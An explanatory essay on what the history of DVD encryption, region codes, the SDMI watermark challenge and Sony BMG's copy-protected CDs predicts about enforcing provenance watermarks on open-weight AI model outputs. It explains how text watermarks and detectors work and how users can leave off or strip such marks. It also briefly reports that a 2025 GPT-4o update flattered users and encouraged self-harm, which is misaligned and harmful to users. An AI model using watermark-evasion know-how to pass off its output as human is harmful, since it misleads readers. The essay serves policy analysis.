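# What the history of copy protection predicts about enforcing provenance on the outputs of open-weight AI models

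## What copy protection and AI provenance marks try to enforce

Copy protection uses technical measures to limit how people copy, play or share a work. It includes digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that publishers put on digital music, films and games. Provenance is information about where content came from and how people have altered it since. AI provenance marks are signals or records which show that a text, image or recording came from a generative AI system.

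Copy protection guards the income of whoever owns the work, while a provenance mark mostly serves strangers who come across the content later. Both have the same enforcement problem, because someone sets a rule for equipment or software that another person controls. A film studio wants disc players to block copying, but the player is in the viewer's home. European and Californian law now requires AI systems to mark what they produce, but the system may be running on the computer of someone who wants the output unmarked.

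Copy protection and AI provenance marks also share techniques. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the watermark from thirteenth-century Italian papermaking, where it soon served as a trademark, to the early 1990s, when researchers began hiding marks in digital media to discourage copying over the internet. Research slowed in the 2010s and revived in the 2020s with image generators and large language models.

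### Models that run on the user's machine

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People usually get the files from a hosting platform, a website or application such as Hugging Face that offers model weights or source code. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it prompts and receive results through a website or programming interface, and the developer controls every step in between.

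*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The developer of an open model also has no central view of how people use it, and users can easily switch off any safeguard outside the weights, such as a filter on the model's answers or software that adds a watermark.

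Marking is much easier to enforce on closed models than on open-weight models, even though users do trick closed models into misbehaving. The company that serves a closed model can mark every answer before sending it, and the user can only edit the marked answer.

### Blocking, instructing and tracing

Copy protection has done three jobs, which depend on the user's equipment to very different degrees.

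Blocking access is the most familiar form of copy protection. The publisher encrypts the work so that only an approved player with the right key can open it. The publisher must therefore put a key, in some form, into every player sold. Defeating this protection for any purpose is circumvention, and anti-circumvention law forbids either the act or the supply of tools for it.

Other systems leave the work readable and attach a signal with instructions for devices, such as to make no copies or only one. The signal works only on devices designed to respond to it, so someone has to persuade or require manufacturers to design them that way.

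Tracing requires nothing of the device. A forensic mark identifies which copy or device a work came from, without blocking its use. Film studios mark copies so that they can trace a leak to whoever received that copy, and Fernandez describes cinema marks that can identify the theatre, seat and time of an illegal recording. According to Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, Apple's iTunes Store at first sold songs that played only on Apple devices and also carried the buyer's name or account details. Between 2007 and 2009, Apple removed the device restriction but kept the buyer's details in the songs.

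A provenance mark most resembles the tracing kind of copy protection. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the usual standard for signed provenance records, distinguishes its records from DRM because they don't restrict anyone's access or use. The resemblance is weaker for open-weight models. A film distributor marks a copy before releasing it. If software on the user's machine marks the output each time the model runs, the marking happens after the developer has released the model, and a duty to mark is in practice an instruction to someone else's device. How much of copy protection's history applies therefore depends on the kind of mark.

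### Metadata, run-time watermarks and weight-embedded watermarks

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. In the C2PA format, the tool that makes or edits an image records details such as when the image was created, how it was changed and whether AI was involved. The tool adds a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the record with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file or the record has been altered. A successful check shows that the record is intact and whether its signer is on a list of trusted signers, but not whether the recorded details are true. The record is also optional and can be removed. C2PA addresses removal by pairing the record with a watermark, or a fingerprint of the content, that can be used to find a stored copy of the record.

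A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself that a detector can find. A run-time watermark comes from the software that runs the model and is separate from the weights. Google's SynthID-Text, which marks the Gemini chatbot's answers, is a run-time watermark. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain that it leaves the model's training alone and changes only the sampling step, in which the software picks the next word from the probabilities the model supplies. They compared about 20 million marked and unmarked answers in live use, and the shares of approving ratings differed by 0.01%. Users apparently lost nothing by the marking, but Google ran the software. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are difficult to enforce on open models, which people run in many separate places. Most watermarks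 are applied at run time, according to a 2024 report on synthetic content by NIST, the US standards agency, and a person who has the source code can disable them without retraining the model.

A weight-embedded watermark is meant to work even when users control the software that runs the model. The weights themselves produce the signal, so ordinary use of the model yields marked output. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method. A "teacher" copy of the model generates text with a run-time watermark switched on, and a "student" copy trains on that text, or on the teacher's word probabilities, until it produces the same pattern unaided. The developer releases the student and keeps the teacher and the detector. *MarkTune* (2025) and *SAME* (2026) start from the same premise, that run-time marks suit a company that controls its own software but fail to bind users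 who control theirs. The durability of weight-embedded marks, meaning how well they survive ordinary changes to the model such as further training or compression, is still an open question and has so far been uneven.

### How a detector finds a text watermark

The easiest detection test to follow is the "green list" test, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Researchers still use it as a reference case, as in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026).

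A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step it gives every token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. To mark the text, the software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a random-number generator, which selects a share g of the vocabulary as the green list for that position. The software then adds a small bonus to every green token's score before the draw. Where several words would do about equally well, the bonus makes a green one more likely. Where one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the software picks that word whether or not it is green.

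The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use about gT green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tg(1 − g)). The detector's score is the distance between the count and that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

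With g = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which a text of this length passes at 75 green tokens. By their formula, an unmarked text would pass it about three times in 100,000.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of marked items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both. In trials of about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, again with g = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 99.4% of the marked texts with a moderate bonus and 72.9% with a bonus half that size. They flagged no unmarked text in either trial. A larger bonus makes detection more reliable but somewhat lowers the quality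 of the writing.

Their theoretical false positive rate is probably too low. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the rate in practice was consistently higher than the z formula predicts. In the worked example, the bell curve behind the formula puts the chance of 80 or more green tokens at about one in two million, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives about one in 450,000. Repetition can add to the error because a pair of words that happens to score green scores again whenever it recurs, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise counting each pair once. Even at a false positive rate of three in 100,000, a platform that tested ten million human-written posts would wrongly accuse about 300 people.

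Marking and detection both require the key. A company that runs its own model can keep the key on its own servers. If an open-weight model adds its watermark at run time, the developer can detect the mark later only if its key is on every user's machine, much as a publisher's key is in every disc player. NIST notes that anyone with such a key could potentially put the mark on other content. Weight-embedded marks have an advantage here because the developer uses the key in training and detection and never has to distribute it.

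### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Text generated without the watermark scores near zero, just as human writing does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave one model the same prompt with the watermark on and with it off. The marked answer had 28 green tokens out of 36, against 9 expected by chance, and scored 7.4. The unmarked answer scored 0.31. The test measures only the text's agreement with one secret key. Other schemes have the same limit. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a different rule for choosing tokens, and unmarked text still receives essentially random values.

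Marked output can also score low. In one failed example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a model asked to continue a sports report reproduced the original almost word for word from memory. The wording was so predictable that the bonus could hardly change it, and the text scored −1.13 despite the watermark. A low score can therefore come from human writing, from a model with no watermark or a different key, or from marked text that was too predictable or has since been rewritten.

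A detector's true positive rate covers only marked items, so a detector with a high rate can still miss most machine-written text. Suppose a school receives 1,000 machine-written essays, and 300 of them come from a service that marks its answers. A detector with a true positive rate of 98% will find 294 and miss the other 706. Dathathri and colleagues say that catching text from unmarked sources takes other methods, such as classifiers trained to recognise machine prose, but that these perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Metadata has a similar limit. When asked whether people should distrust media without its records, C2PA answers "Maybe", because adding them is voluntary.

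Users of open-weight models can leave out the marking. The detector cannot distinguish the resulting text from a person's, so it cannot reveal that anyone broke the rule.

### What or whom a mark identifies

People ask provenance marks to do at least three things, and a mark that is adequate for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding goal is to tell readers that AI produced something. A mark that carries no information beyond its presence is enough for this, and NIST reports that most proposed text watermarks are of this kind. Liu and colleagues object that the resulting label can mislead, since the person who wrote the prompts and revised the result may have contributed a good deal to the text, and that it is unfair to non-native speakers who use a model to polish their language.

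Identifying the model that produced a text requires a key or identifier specific to that model. Xue and colleagues call this goal "model-level provenance" and design for the owner of a released model who wants to know whether a text carries that model's watermark. This information is useful for attribution and for defending intellectual property. But if every developer has a private scheme, a reader who wants to check a suspicious text must try one detector after another.

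A mark can identify the person responsible only if it differs from user to user. A company that serves a closed model knows which account sent each prompt and could in principle write an account number into the watermark. Liu and colleagues favour marks that have room for such details, at least where users want to trace their own documents. NIST raises a privacy concern, because hidden marks are built to persist and a person may not know that one is there. C2PA keeps personal identity out of its core standard and leaves it to optional extensions.

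Open-weight models make this last aim much harder. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the same weights, and so the same weight-embedded watermark. Finding that watermark in a fraudulent letter would only narrow the source to a model that may have millions of copies in circulation. Apple could connect a leaked song to a customer because it wrote the name on the buyer's account into each file it sold. To do the same, a developer or hosting platform would have to give every downloader a differently marked copy and record who received which. Even then, the record would name only the first recipient of a file that anyone can pass on.

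## DVD encryption and region codes

Film studios began selling DVDs in early 1997 and encrypted nearly all of them with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Encrypted discs played only on equipment with a licensed key. The licence also required players to enforce region codes by rejecting discs sold for other parts of the world. Programmers defeated the encryption in 1999. Region codes were much easier to get around, because some manufacturers and shops sold players that didn't enforce them.

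### Keys, licences and players

John Hoy was president of the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses CSS. He described the system as a compromise, according to the Oslo first instance court in *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003). Film companies feared that people would copy digital films without losing quality. Electronics companies wanted the studios' cooperation because they needed something to sell.

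CSS used three layers of keys. A title key encrypted the film, and a disc key encrypted the title key. Each disc stored about 400 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player with any one of these player keys could recover the disc key, then the title key, then the film, so every licensed player could decrypt every disc.

A manufacturer had to sign a contract to get a player key. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described the terms in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). DVD CCA charged no royalty, only an administrative fee of one million yen (then about $9,200) for each category of licence. The manufacturer had to keep the keys secret and could not build equipment with a digital output usable for copying. A licensee that guarded its keys badly risked large damages, according to Norway's Borgarting Appellate Court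 in *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003).

The contract was at least as important as the encryption. Many buyers would have liked a player that copied discs or ignored region codes, and a manufacturer could easily have built one. But a player needed a key to play the studios' films, and to get one, the manufacturer had to accept rules about copying and regions that had nothing to do with decryption.

Hundreds of manufacturers licensed CSS, and one careless licensee could expose the system. The cipher was also weak. US export law at the time prohibited keys longer than 40 bits, and when the programmer Frank Stevenson analysed CSS in late 1999, he found that its effective strength was only 16 bits, equivalent to about 65,000 possible keys rather than the roughly one trillion that 40 bits allow.

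### DeCSS

On 6 October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, published DeCSS, a Windows program that saved an unencrypted copy of a DVD to a hard drive. He had worked with people he knew only by their online names. One of them had taken the decryption code and a key from a software player made by Xing, which had protected its keys poorly. Johansen added a user interface so that people with no special knowledge could run the program.

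DVD CCA could have responded by ending support for the Xing key on new discs. Johansen worried about this and withdrew the source code he had posted by mistake, which contained the key. Ending support for one key soon became useless, because by 9 October another programmer, Brian Demsky, had identified about 400 player keys. DVD CCA could not withdraw them all without making new discs unplayable on the players it had licensed. Stevenson later published a program that needed no player key.

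The studios also could not easily replace CSS. The New York district court compared publishing DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a newspaper, but noted that a bank can reset its lock much more cheaply. A new system might have made existing DVD players obsolete, and by August 2000 more than five million American households owned one.

The studios sent letters demanding that websites remove DeCSS. Some sites complied and others refused. Within months, hundreds of sites offered the program. People also printed versions of it on T-shirts and put them into poems and songs. The *Wall Street Journal* published one of the CSS keys.

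### Three court cases and their effect

In January 2000 eight film studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, under the new American anti-circumvention law. Corley had posted DeCSS on the magazine's website. He took the program down when the court issued a preliminary injunction, but he kept links to other sites that offered it. By July his list had grown to nearly 500.

Corley argued that a permanent ban would be futile because DeCSS had already spread. Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted that this possibility troubled him, but he granted the ban in August 2000 because otherwise defendants could escape an injunction by encouraging enough other people to break the same law. He reasoned that a court can stop someone who is about to set fire to a pasture even if part of it has already burned. He also banned deliberate linking to DeCSS, chiefly because links led to foreign sites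 that American courts might not be able to reach.

Kaplan's reasoning about fairness between the parties is sound, but it would hold even if the injunction made DeCSS no harder to find. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the injunction in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen himself under a criminal law on breaking into protected data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and the appeal court did so unanimously that December. Johansen had bought his films lawfully. The appeal judges thought that the buyer of something as easily scratched as a DVD must be allowed to make a copy, and that small print on the cover could not take away this right under copyright law. The prosecution had no evidence that anyone had used DeCSS on illegally acquired films. According to the European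 Audiovisual Observatory, the remaining charge of attempted assistance failed because the program had a lawful use, even though it might be misused. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2004, according to a reader's report in Slashdot's *DVD-Jon Completely Clear*.

The acquittals did not guarantee that later programmers would also be acquitted. Europe had since adopted a directive with rules on circumvention devices, and the European Audiovisual Observatory warned after the first trial that a court applying newer law might decide differently.

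DVD CCA's own lawsuit, in California, relied on trade secret law. The defendants included Andrew Bunner, who had read about DeCSS on the technology site Slashdot and posted a copy. Bunner told PBS (2003) that he wanted to help produce an open-source DVD player. The trial court ordered him to remove the program. An appeal court reversed the order on free speech grounds, but the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). The state's attorney general, who had argued the case in person, praised the ruling (2003) as a defence against "blatant piracy".

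The Supreme Court had ruled for DVD CCA only on the assumption that CSS was still a trade secret, and it called its own decision "quite limited" (Stanford CIS, 2003). The appeal court now had to examine the facts. Eaton-Salners (2004), in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, recounts that DVD CCA tried to drop the case at this point, probably because its claim was so weak. The appeal court went ahead and lifted the injunction in February 2004. Its reason, according to Adams (2004) in *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, was that people had republished DeCSS so quickly and widely that the information had probably stopped being secret before DVD CCA went to court.

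None of these rulings made DeCSS scarce. According to Eaton-Salners, a Google search for the name found more than 100,000 pages around the time of the first California injunction and more than 225,000 in March 2004. Many of those pages must have only discussed the program, so the figures are a poor count of copies, but they show no sign of decline. Jurisdiction also limited the lawsuits. CDRinfo's *Justices decree DVD show must go on* reports that, in a related case, the California Supreme Court held that DVD CCA could not sue a Texas man in California for posting the program.

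The American injunction limited who could openly distribute DeCSS. Corley had to stop, and any American business that offered a DVD copier now had reason to expect a lawsuit. People who wanted DeCSS had to get it from less prominent or foreign sites, which was a small inconvenience.

### AACS and replaceable keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protected HD DVD and Blu-ray, the high-definition discs that followed DVD. Its designers expected leaks. Each disc carries a media key block, which is data that a player combines with its own device keys to calculate the key it needs. If someone extracts a player's device keys, the licensing body can put a new block on later discs. According to the system's documentation, quoted in BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed AACS Encryption*, the compromised player then calculates a different key from all the other players and so can't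 play the new discs.

AACS therefore had to recover from breaks as well as resist them. Early in 2007, *More AACS Cracking*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, said the interesting thing to watch would be how well the two disc formats recovered.

At first, someone with the right skills had to obtain each HD DVD or Blu-ray film and publish a key for it before ordinary users could copy it. Then, in February 2007, a forum user called Arnezami published a "processing key", an intermediate value that players calculate to derive a film's own key. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, explained that a quirk in how the licensing body had chosen its keys meant that this one, which should have had limited reach, apparently worked for every disc on the market in both formats.

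The licensing body issued new keys, and the published key would not open discs made after 23 April. The body also sent legal demands to websites that displayed the old key. At the start of May the news site Digg removed a story containing the key, and users protested by posting it repeatedly until Digg gave up. The legal demands made the old key famous and did little to protect new discs. *HD-DVD Processing Keys Getting Some Late Play* (2007), a blog post from that week, described the dispute as odd, because the key was months old and its replacement was already on the way. The blogger had mentioned the key in February and was now getting a rush of visitors.

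Discs with the new keys were due on 22 May. About a week earlier, SlySoft, which sold disc-copying software, had updated its program to handle them. Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reported on 30 May that a new processing key was also public. *Copy-Protection Game Changes From Whac-A-Mole to Keep Away* (2007) reported that the licensing body could not issue another update for 90 days.

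So the first renewal did not restore control. The first key would always open the older discs, and SlySoft's customers could copy the new ones before they reached shops. According to *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007), Richard Doherty, a Microsoft director closely involved with the licensing body, blamed the original attack on certain software players and still had confidence in the system. He had a point, because AACS, unlike CSS, could exclude a weak player. But the licensing body had to find out which keys had leaked before it could replace them.

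Key revocation also changed how the people breaking AACS behaved. The computer scientist Ed Felten thought that SlySoft had probably found its new key well before the update and kept quiet until the replacement discs were ready. Everyone can use a published key until the next update, but the licensing body can also see which key to revoke, so a company that sells copying software does better to hide the key inside its product. A free program written in 1999 could go on breaking CSS indefinitely, but copying the latest films under AACS required someone to keep finding new keys, which a commercial supplier had reason to do. I think this was a real gain for the studios, though a much smaller one than they had planned.

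Renewal also burdens people who have copied nothing, because everyone who owns a revoked player needs an update before it will play new films. This is a nuisance for owners of software players and a more serious problem for owners of standalone players with no internet connection.

### Region codes

Unlike CSS, which mostly hindered people who wanted to copy a film, region codes hindered people who had paid for a disc and wanted to watch it. A disc carried the code of the region where the studio meant to sell it, and a player was supposed to accept only discs from its own region. The United States was region 1, and Europe shared region 2 with parts of Asia.

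The studios gave the Borgarting Appellate Court several reasons for releasing films at different times in different countries. They had trouble producing enough master copies at once, many countries needed dubbing or subtitles, and censors could delay a release. American sales also helped them predict how a film would do elsewhere. Region codes kept American discs from reaching viewers in countries where the film had not yet opened.

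Region codes also let studios charge different prices in different markets. The Norwegian court found that DVDs cost about 50% less in the United States than in Europe. Europeans could save money by importing American discs, but they had to bypass the region code to watch them.

A licensed player had the key and could have played a foreign disc, but its manufacturer had programmed it not to. Region codes therefore belong with the signals that instruct devices, and they worked only as long as manufacturers wanted to keep their promise to DVD CCA or feared the consequences of breaking it.

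The Norwegian judges noted that by 2003 customers could buy licensed players whose software removed the region restriction, in breach of the licence. The court gave no sales figures, so its finding shows that these players were sold openly, but not how many were sold. This failure differed from DeCSS because nobody had to publish a secret or teach the public to use a new program. Manufacturers were competing for customers, and a player that accepted more discs was a better product. The buyer might never know that the licence forbade removing the restriction.

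Some public authorities took the buyers' side. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission advised that players that enforced region codes might breach the country's competition law. It also intervened in a case about Sony's PlayStation, which checked each disc for a code that ordinary copying did not reproduce. The console refused discs without the right code, so it blocked genuine games from other regions as well as pirated copies. Sony sued Eddy Stevens, a Sydney trader, under Australia's anti-circumvention law for selling and fitting chips that overcame the check. The commission argued in the trial court that consumers had legitimate uses for the chips, such as playing games they had bought abroad.

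In Stevens v Sony (2005), the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for Stevens. The law protected measures that prevented or inhibited copyright infringement. Sony's check worked only when someone tried to play a game, after any illegal copy had already been made, and the court held that playing the game did not itself infringe. Sony argued that the check still discouraged piracy because a copy nobody could play was hardly worth making. The judges thought this general deterrent effect was not enough, and they were wary of reading the law so broadly that it protected a manufacturer's division of the world into markets. Australia widened the law in 2006 after a trade agreement with the United States, but it excluded from protection controls that stop people playing genuine films and games from abroad.

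Nintendo v PC Box (2014) concerned an Italian retailer, PC Box, that sold devices allowing Nintendo's consoles to run software Nintendo had not approved. Nintendo said the devices enabled piracy. PC Box answered that its customers wanted to play music and videos, and that Nintendo was trying to shut out independent software. The European Court of Justice accepted that the law could protect a lock divided between the game and the console, which is close to what Sony had failed to establish in Australia. But the court required the lock to be proportionate. It said national courts should ask whether another measure would protect the games equally well while interfering less with lawful activities, and should look at how often people used the devices for piracy. The Milan court that had referred the case later ruled for Nintendo.

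Under the two judgments, an Australian who lawfully imported a foreign game could rely on a rule made for that situation, but a European importer would have to persuade a court that the lock went further than it needed to, using evidence of how other owners used the same device.

The film industry gradually relaxed region coding. DVD had six regions, Blu-ray has three, and Ultra HD Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2016, has none.

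### Who bore the cost

CSS licensing first hurt Linux users, who had no licensed DVD player in the autumn of 1999. Linux programmers generally publish their source code so that others can inspect and improve it, but CSS licensees had to keep their keys secret. By the time of Corley's trial in 2000, two companies had licences to produce Linux players, and Kaplan saw no reason why others could not get them. A licensed player would serve Linux users who only wanted to watch films, but no licensee could release an open-source player without disclosing its keys.

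Kaplan doubted Johansen's claim that he had built DeCSS for Linux, since the program ran on Windows. The Norwegian appeal judges believed it, because Linux did not yet support the file system that DVDs used. The disagreement made no difference to the American case, because the law there prohibited offering the tool regardless of why its author had made it.

Region codes could stop DVDs that Norwegians had bought abroad from playing at home. Some discs from Norwegian shops also failed to play, because the shops stocked films meant for other regions. The covers stated the region, but the court thought ordinary customers might find the marking hard to read.

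Teachers and libraries needed to copy DVDs as well as watch them. Kaplan acknowledged that a film scholar might want to show students short extracts from several films, which copyright law could permit but licensed players did not allow. He thought the harm was slight because nearly every film was also available on videotape, but this reason weakened as tapes disappeared. He also noted that a disc stays encrypted after the film's copyright expires. American regulators first allowed film professors to bypass CSS for classroom extracts in 2006. Libraries did not get a similar exemption for replacing damaged discs until 2021.

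### What the studios got in return

Supporters of CSS reply that it only had to make copying too much trouble for an ordinary customer and give manufacturers a reason to sign the licence, not stop a determined programmer.

At first, slow connections and expensive equipment did much to deter casual copying. The Norwegian judges estimated that in 1999 a full film would have taken about 12 days to send over a digital telephone line, and a DVD burner cost about $2,500. But at the New York trial in 2000, the studios' expert said he had decrypted a film in under 45 minutes and swapped it online for another in about six hours. Preparing the compressed copy, however, had taken him between 10 and 20 hours, so this was still a hobby for enthusiasts. Some commercial pirates could duplicate a disc with its encryption intact, so CSS was no obstacle to them.

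DVD sales fit the studios' later defence of CSS better than their case in court. Kaplan found in 2000 that the spread of DeCSS threatened "ultimately to injure or destroy" the studios' ability to distribute films on DVD. At that time DVDs brought in about 14% of Warner Brothers' film income (35% of the 40% that came from home video). By the Norwegian appeal in 2003, they brought in 48% (80% of 60%). Americans were expected to spend up to $15.4 billion on DVDs that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DVD Group Seeks Reversal of Ruling on Decoding Tool*. The same article gives DVD CCA's estimate that film companies were losing more than $3 billion a year to piracy, a figure not limited to copies made with DeCSS.

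DVDs became a major source of income for the studios while anyone with an internet connection could download a program that unlocked them, so the studios did not need CSS to stay unbroken. It is harder to say whether they needed CSS at all, because nobody knows how unencrypted DVDs would have sold. The studios had been reluctant to release films on DVD without protection, so CSS may have helped by persuading them to use the format.

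The licence is arguably the part of CSS that lasted. In 2008 RealNetworks, a software company that held a CSS licence, released a program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. It asked a court to declare that the program broke neither the licence nor the anti-circumvention law. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California instead barred the company from selling it. Free programs that did the same job had been online for nearly a decade, but DVD CCA could still enforce its rules against a company that had a contract, a known address and a business to lose.

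## Music: the SDMI watermark, Sony BMG's discs and the end of protected downloads

Record companies had no equivalent of the DVD licence to control the makers of music players. They had sold unencrypted CDs since the early 1980s, any computer could turn a CD into MP3 files, and manufacturers needed nobody's permission to make portable players for those files. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued the manufacturer Diamond for selling an MP3 player without copy protection but lost, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Record companies then tried a watermark that players would be built to respond to, software that installed itself from CDs, and encrypted downloads.

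### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), founded in 1998, was a consortium of record companies and technology firms. It wanted music players to check each song for a watermark before accepting it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues worked out the probable design from SDMI's published call for proposals. A player would reject a marked song that had been compressed, because people usually compressed songs before sending them over the internet. This seemed to require both a robust mark, which would survive compression and show that the song was protected, and a fragile mark, which compression would damage. Songs with no mark would play normally, since people already owned millions of unmarked CDs.

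In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to spend about three weeks trying to break six candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark it supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. Entrants had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They submitted their attempts through a website and learned there whether they had succeeded. SDMI did not explain how the watermarks worked or provide the software that added and detected them.

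The computer scientist Edward Felten entered the contest with colleagues at Princeton and Rice. SDMI's website confirmed that they had defeated all four watermarks. They gave up any share of the prize money because winners had to promise not to discuss their findings.

SDMI could still dispute the sound quality. Its expert listeners later approved the group's entries for one of the watermarks, but Craver and colleagues acknowledged continuing debate about whether their other entries had damaged the music too much. They were confident that they could do better with more watermarked music, but SDMI's terms allowed entrants to use the samples only during the challenge. They also pointed out that a real infringer would have had more information than SDMI gave entrants and would probably have ignored the deadline, so in these respects the test was easier on the watermarks than real use would have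 been.

### The legal threat and the end of SDMI

The group planned to present its results at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten, copying Princeton and the workshop's organisers. In the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, he said that one of the watermarks, made by Verance, was already used commercially on DVD-Audio discs. He argued that the challenge's terms did not allow entrants to publish, and warned of action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American anti-circumvention law. He asked the group to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

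Felten announced at the workshop that the group would not present the paper. In June the researchers asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The RIAA (2001) told the judge that it and SDMI had repeatedly said publicly that they did not intend to sue. The group presented the paper in August at a security conference in Washington, and IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory. The court dismissed the case in November, and the researchers did not appeal, citing assurances that nobody would repeat the threats.

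The letter therefore delayed the paper by about four months but did not repair the watermarks. SDMI had stopped work before the paper appeared. In May 2001 it announced that its members could not agree on a screening technology, and it never resumed. The challenge probably hurt SDMI, but it also had a commercial problem. As with region-free DVD players, a player without the restriction was a better product, and manufacturers could sell one without SDMI's approval.

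### How far SDMI resembles an AI watermark

SDMI is the closest precedent for a watermark meant to survive attempts to remove it by someone who has the work. Removing a watermark means altering the work while keeping it usable, whereas breaking DVD encryption gave a perfect copy of the film. The designer has to make the mark faint enough not to spoil the work, which also makes it easier to damage. Entrants in the SDMI challenge had the same goal as someone who wants to pass off AI output as human work, and they succeeded without seeing the detector's code.

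If SDMI had been deployed, every compliant player would have contained a detector, so its owner could have tested altered songs at home. An AI developer can keep its detector private, but then strangers who come across the content cannot check it for the mark. A public detector lets anyone trying to remove the mark test each attempt, as SDMI's website did for its contest entrants.

A single unmarked copy of a song could also supply everyone on the internet. AI output is new each time, so a user has to remove the watermark from every text or image separately. This favours AI watermarks, at least while the model still marks its output. If someone removes a watermark embedded in the model's weights and shares the altered weights, other users can get unmarked output with no further effort, just as they could get an unmarked song.

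SDMI offers less guidance on run-time watermarks, which the user of an open-weight model can leave off instead of having to remove.

### Sony BMG's copy-protected CDs

Record companies could not encrypt CDs either, because ordinary CD players could not have read them. Felten and Halderman explain in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* that an effective scheme therefore had to install software on the buyer's computer to interfere when other programs tried to read the disc.

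Sony BMG, the world's second-largest record company, licensed two such programs, XCP from the British company First 4 Internet and MediaMax from the American company SunnComm. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint *In the Matter of SONY BMG Music Entertainment* (2007), both programs limited buyers to three direct copies of a disc and restricted which portable players could receive the songs. Buyers could not transfer the songs directly to an iPod.

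XCP also hid its files from Windows and from security software, so viruses could use the same hiding place. The newer version of MediaMax installed files before the buyer saw the licence agreement, and left them there even if the buyer rejected it. The discs came without an uninstaller, and people who tried to remove XCP by hand could disable their CD drives. On many discs, the bundled music player sent the computer's IP address and the album's identity to a company server.

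The security researcher Mark Russinovich found XCP on his own computer and described it on his blog on 31 October 2005. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs in November and offered buyers unprotected replacements. It also released uninstallers for both programs, but Halderman and Felten report in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that these created serious security holes of their own. Safe versions followed in December.

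The New Jersey Attorney General's *In the Matter of SONY BMG Music Entertainment* (2006), a settlement with 39 states and the District of Columbia, gives the number of titles and discs shipped. The sales figures come from the FTC.

| Software | Titles | Discs shipped | Discs sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCP (2005) | 52 | about 5 million | about 3 million |
| MediaMax 5.0 (2005) | 27 | 6.9 million | 5.7 million |
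| MediaMax 3.0 (from 2003) | 35 | 10.3 million | 8.4 million |

More than a year after the recall began, about 3 million XCP discs had not come back. Customers had bought about the same number, which suggests that the recall mostly recovered unsold stock. Returning a disc did not remove the software from the buyer's computer.

Sony BMG agreed to pay California $750,000 in penalties and costs, and to refund Californians up to $175 each for repairs, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006). The California and Texas settlements came to $1.5 million, Pollstar's *Gigs & Bytes* reported. The larger group of states received at least $4.25 million, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Settlement with SONY/BMG to Resolve Secret Software Case* (2006). The state settlements cost the company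 about 34 cents per disc sold, not counting the recall or a separate settlement with buyers who had sued.

The FTC's settlement, announced in January 2007, required Sony BMG to exchange discs and pay up to $150 for repairs. The company also had to state any copying limits on the packaging, get consent before installing software and provide a reasonable way to remove it. FTC chairman Deborah Platt Majoras said in the agency's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, "Consumers' computers belong to them." The regulators objected to the hidden software and the damage it did, not to copy protection as such, and the states expressly took no position on whether a company may limit copies.

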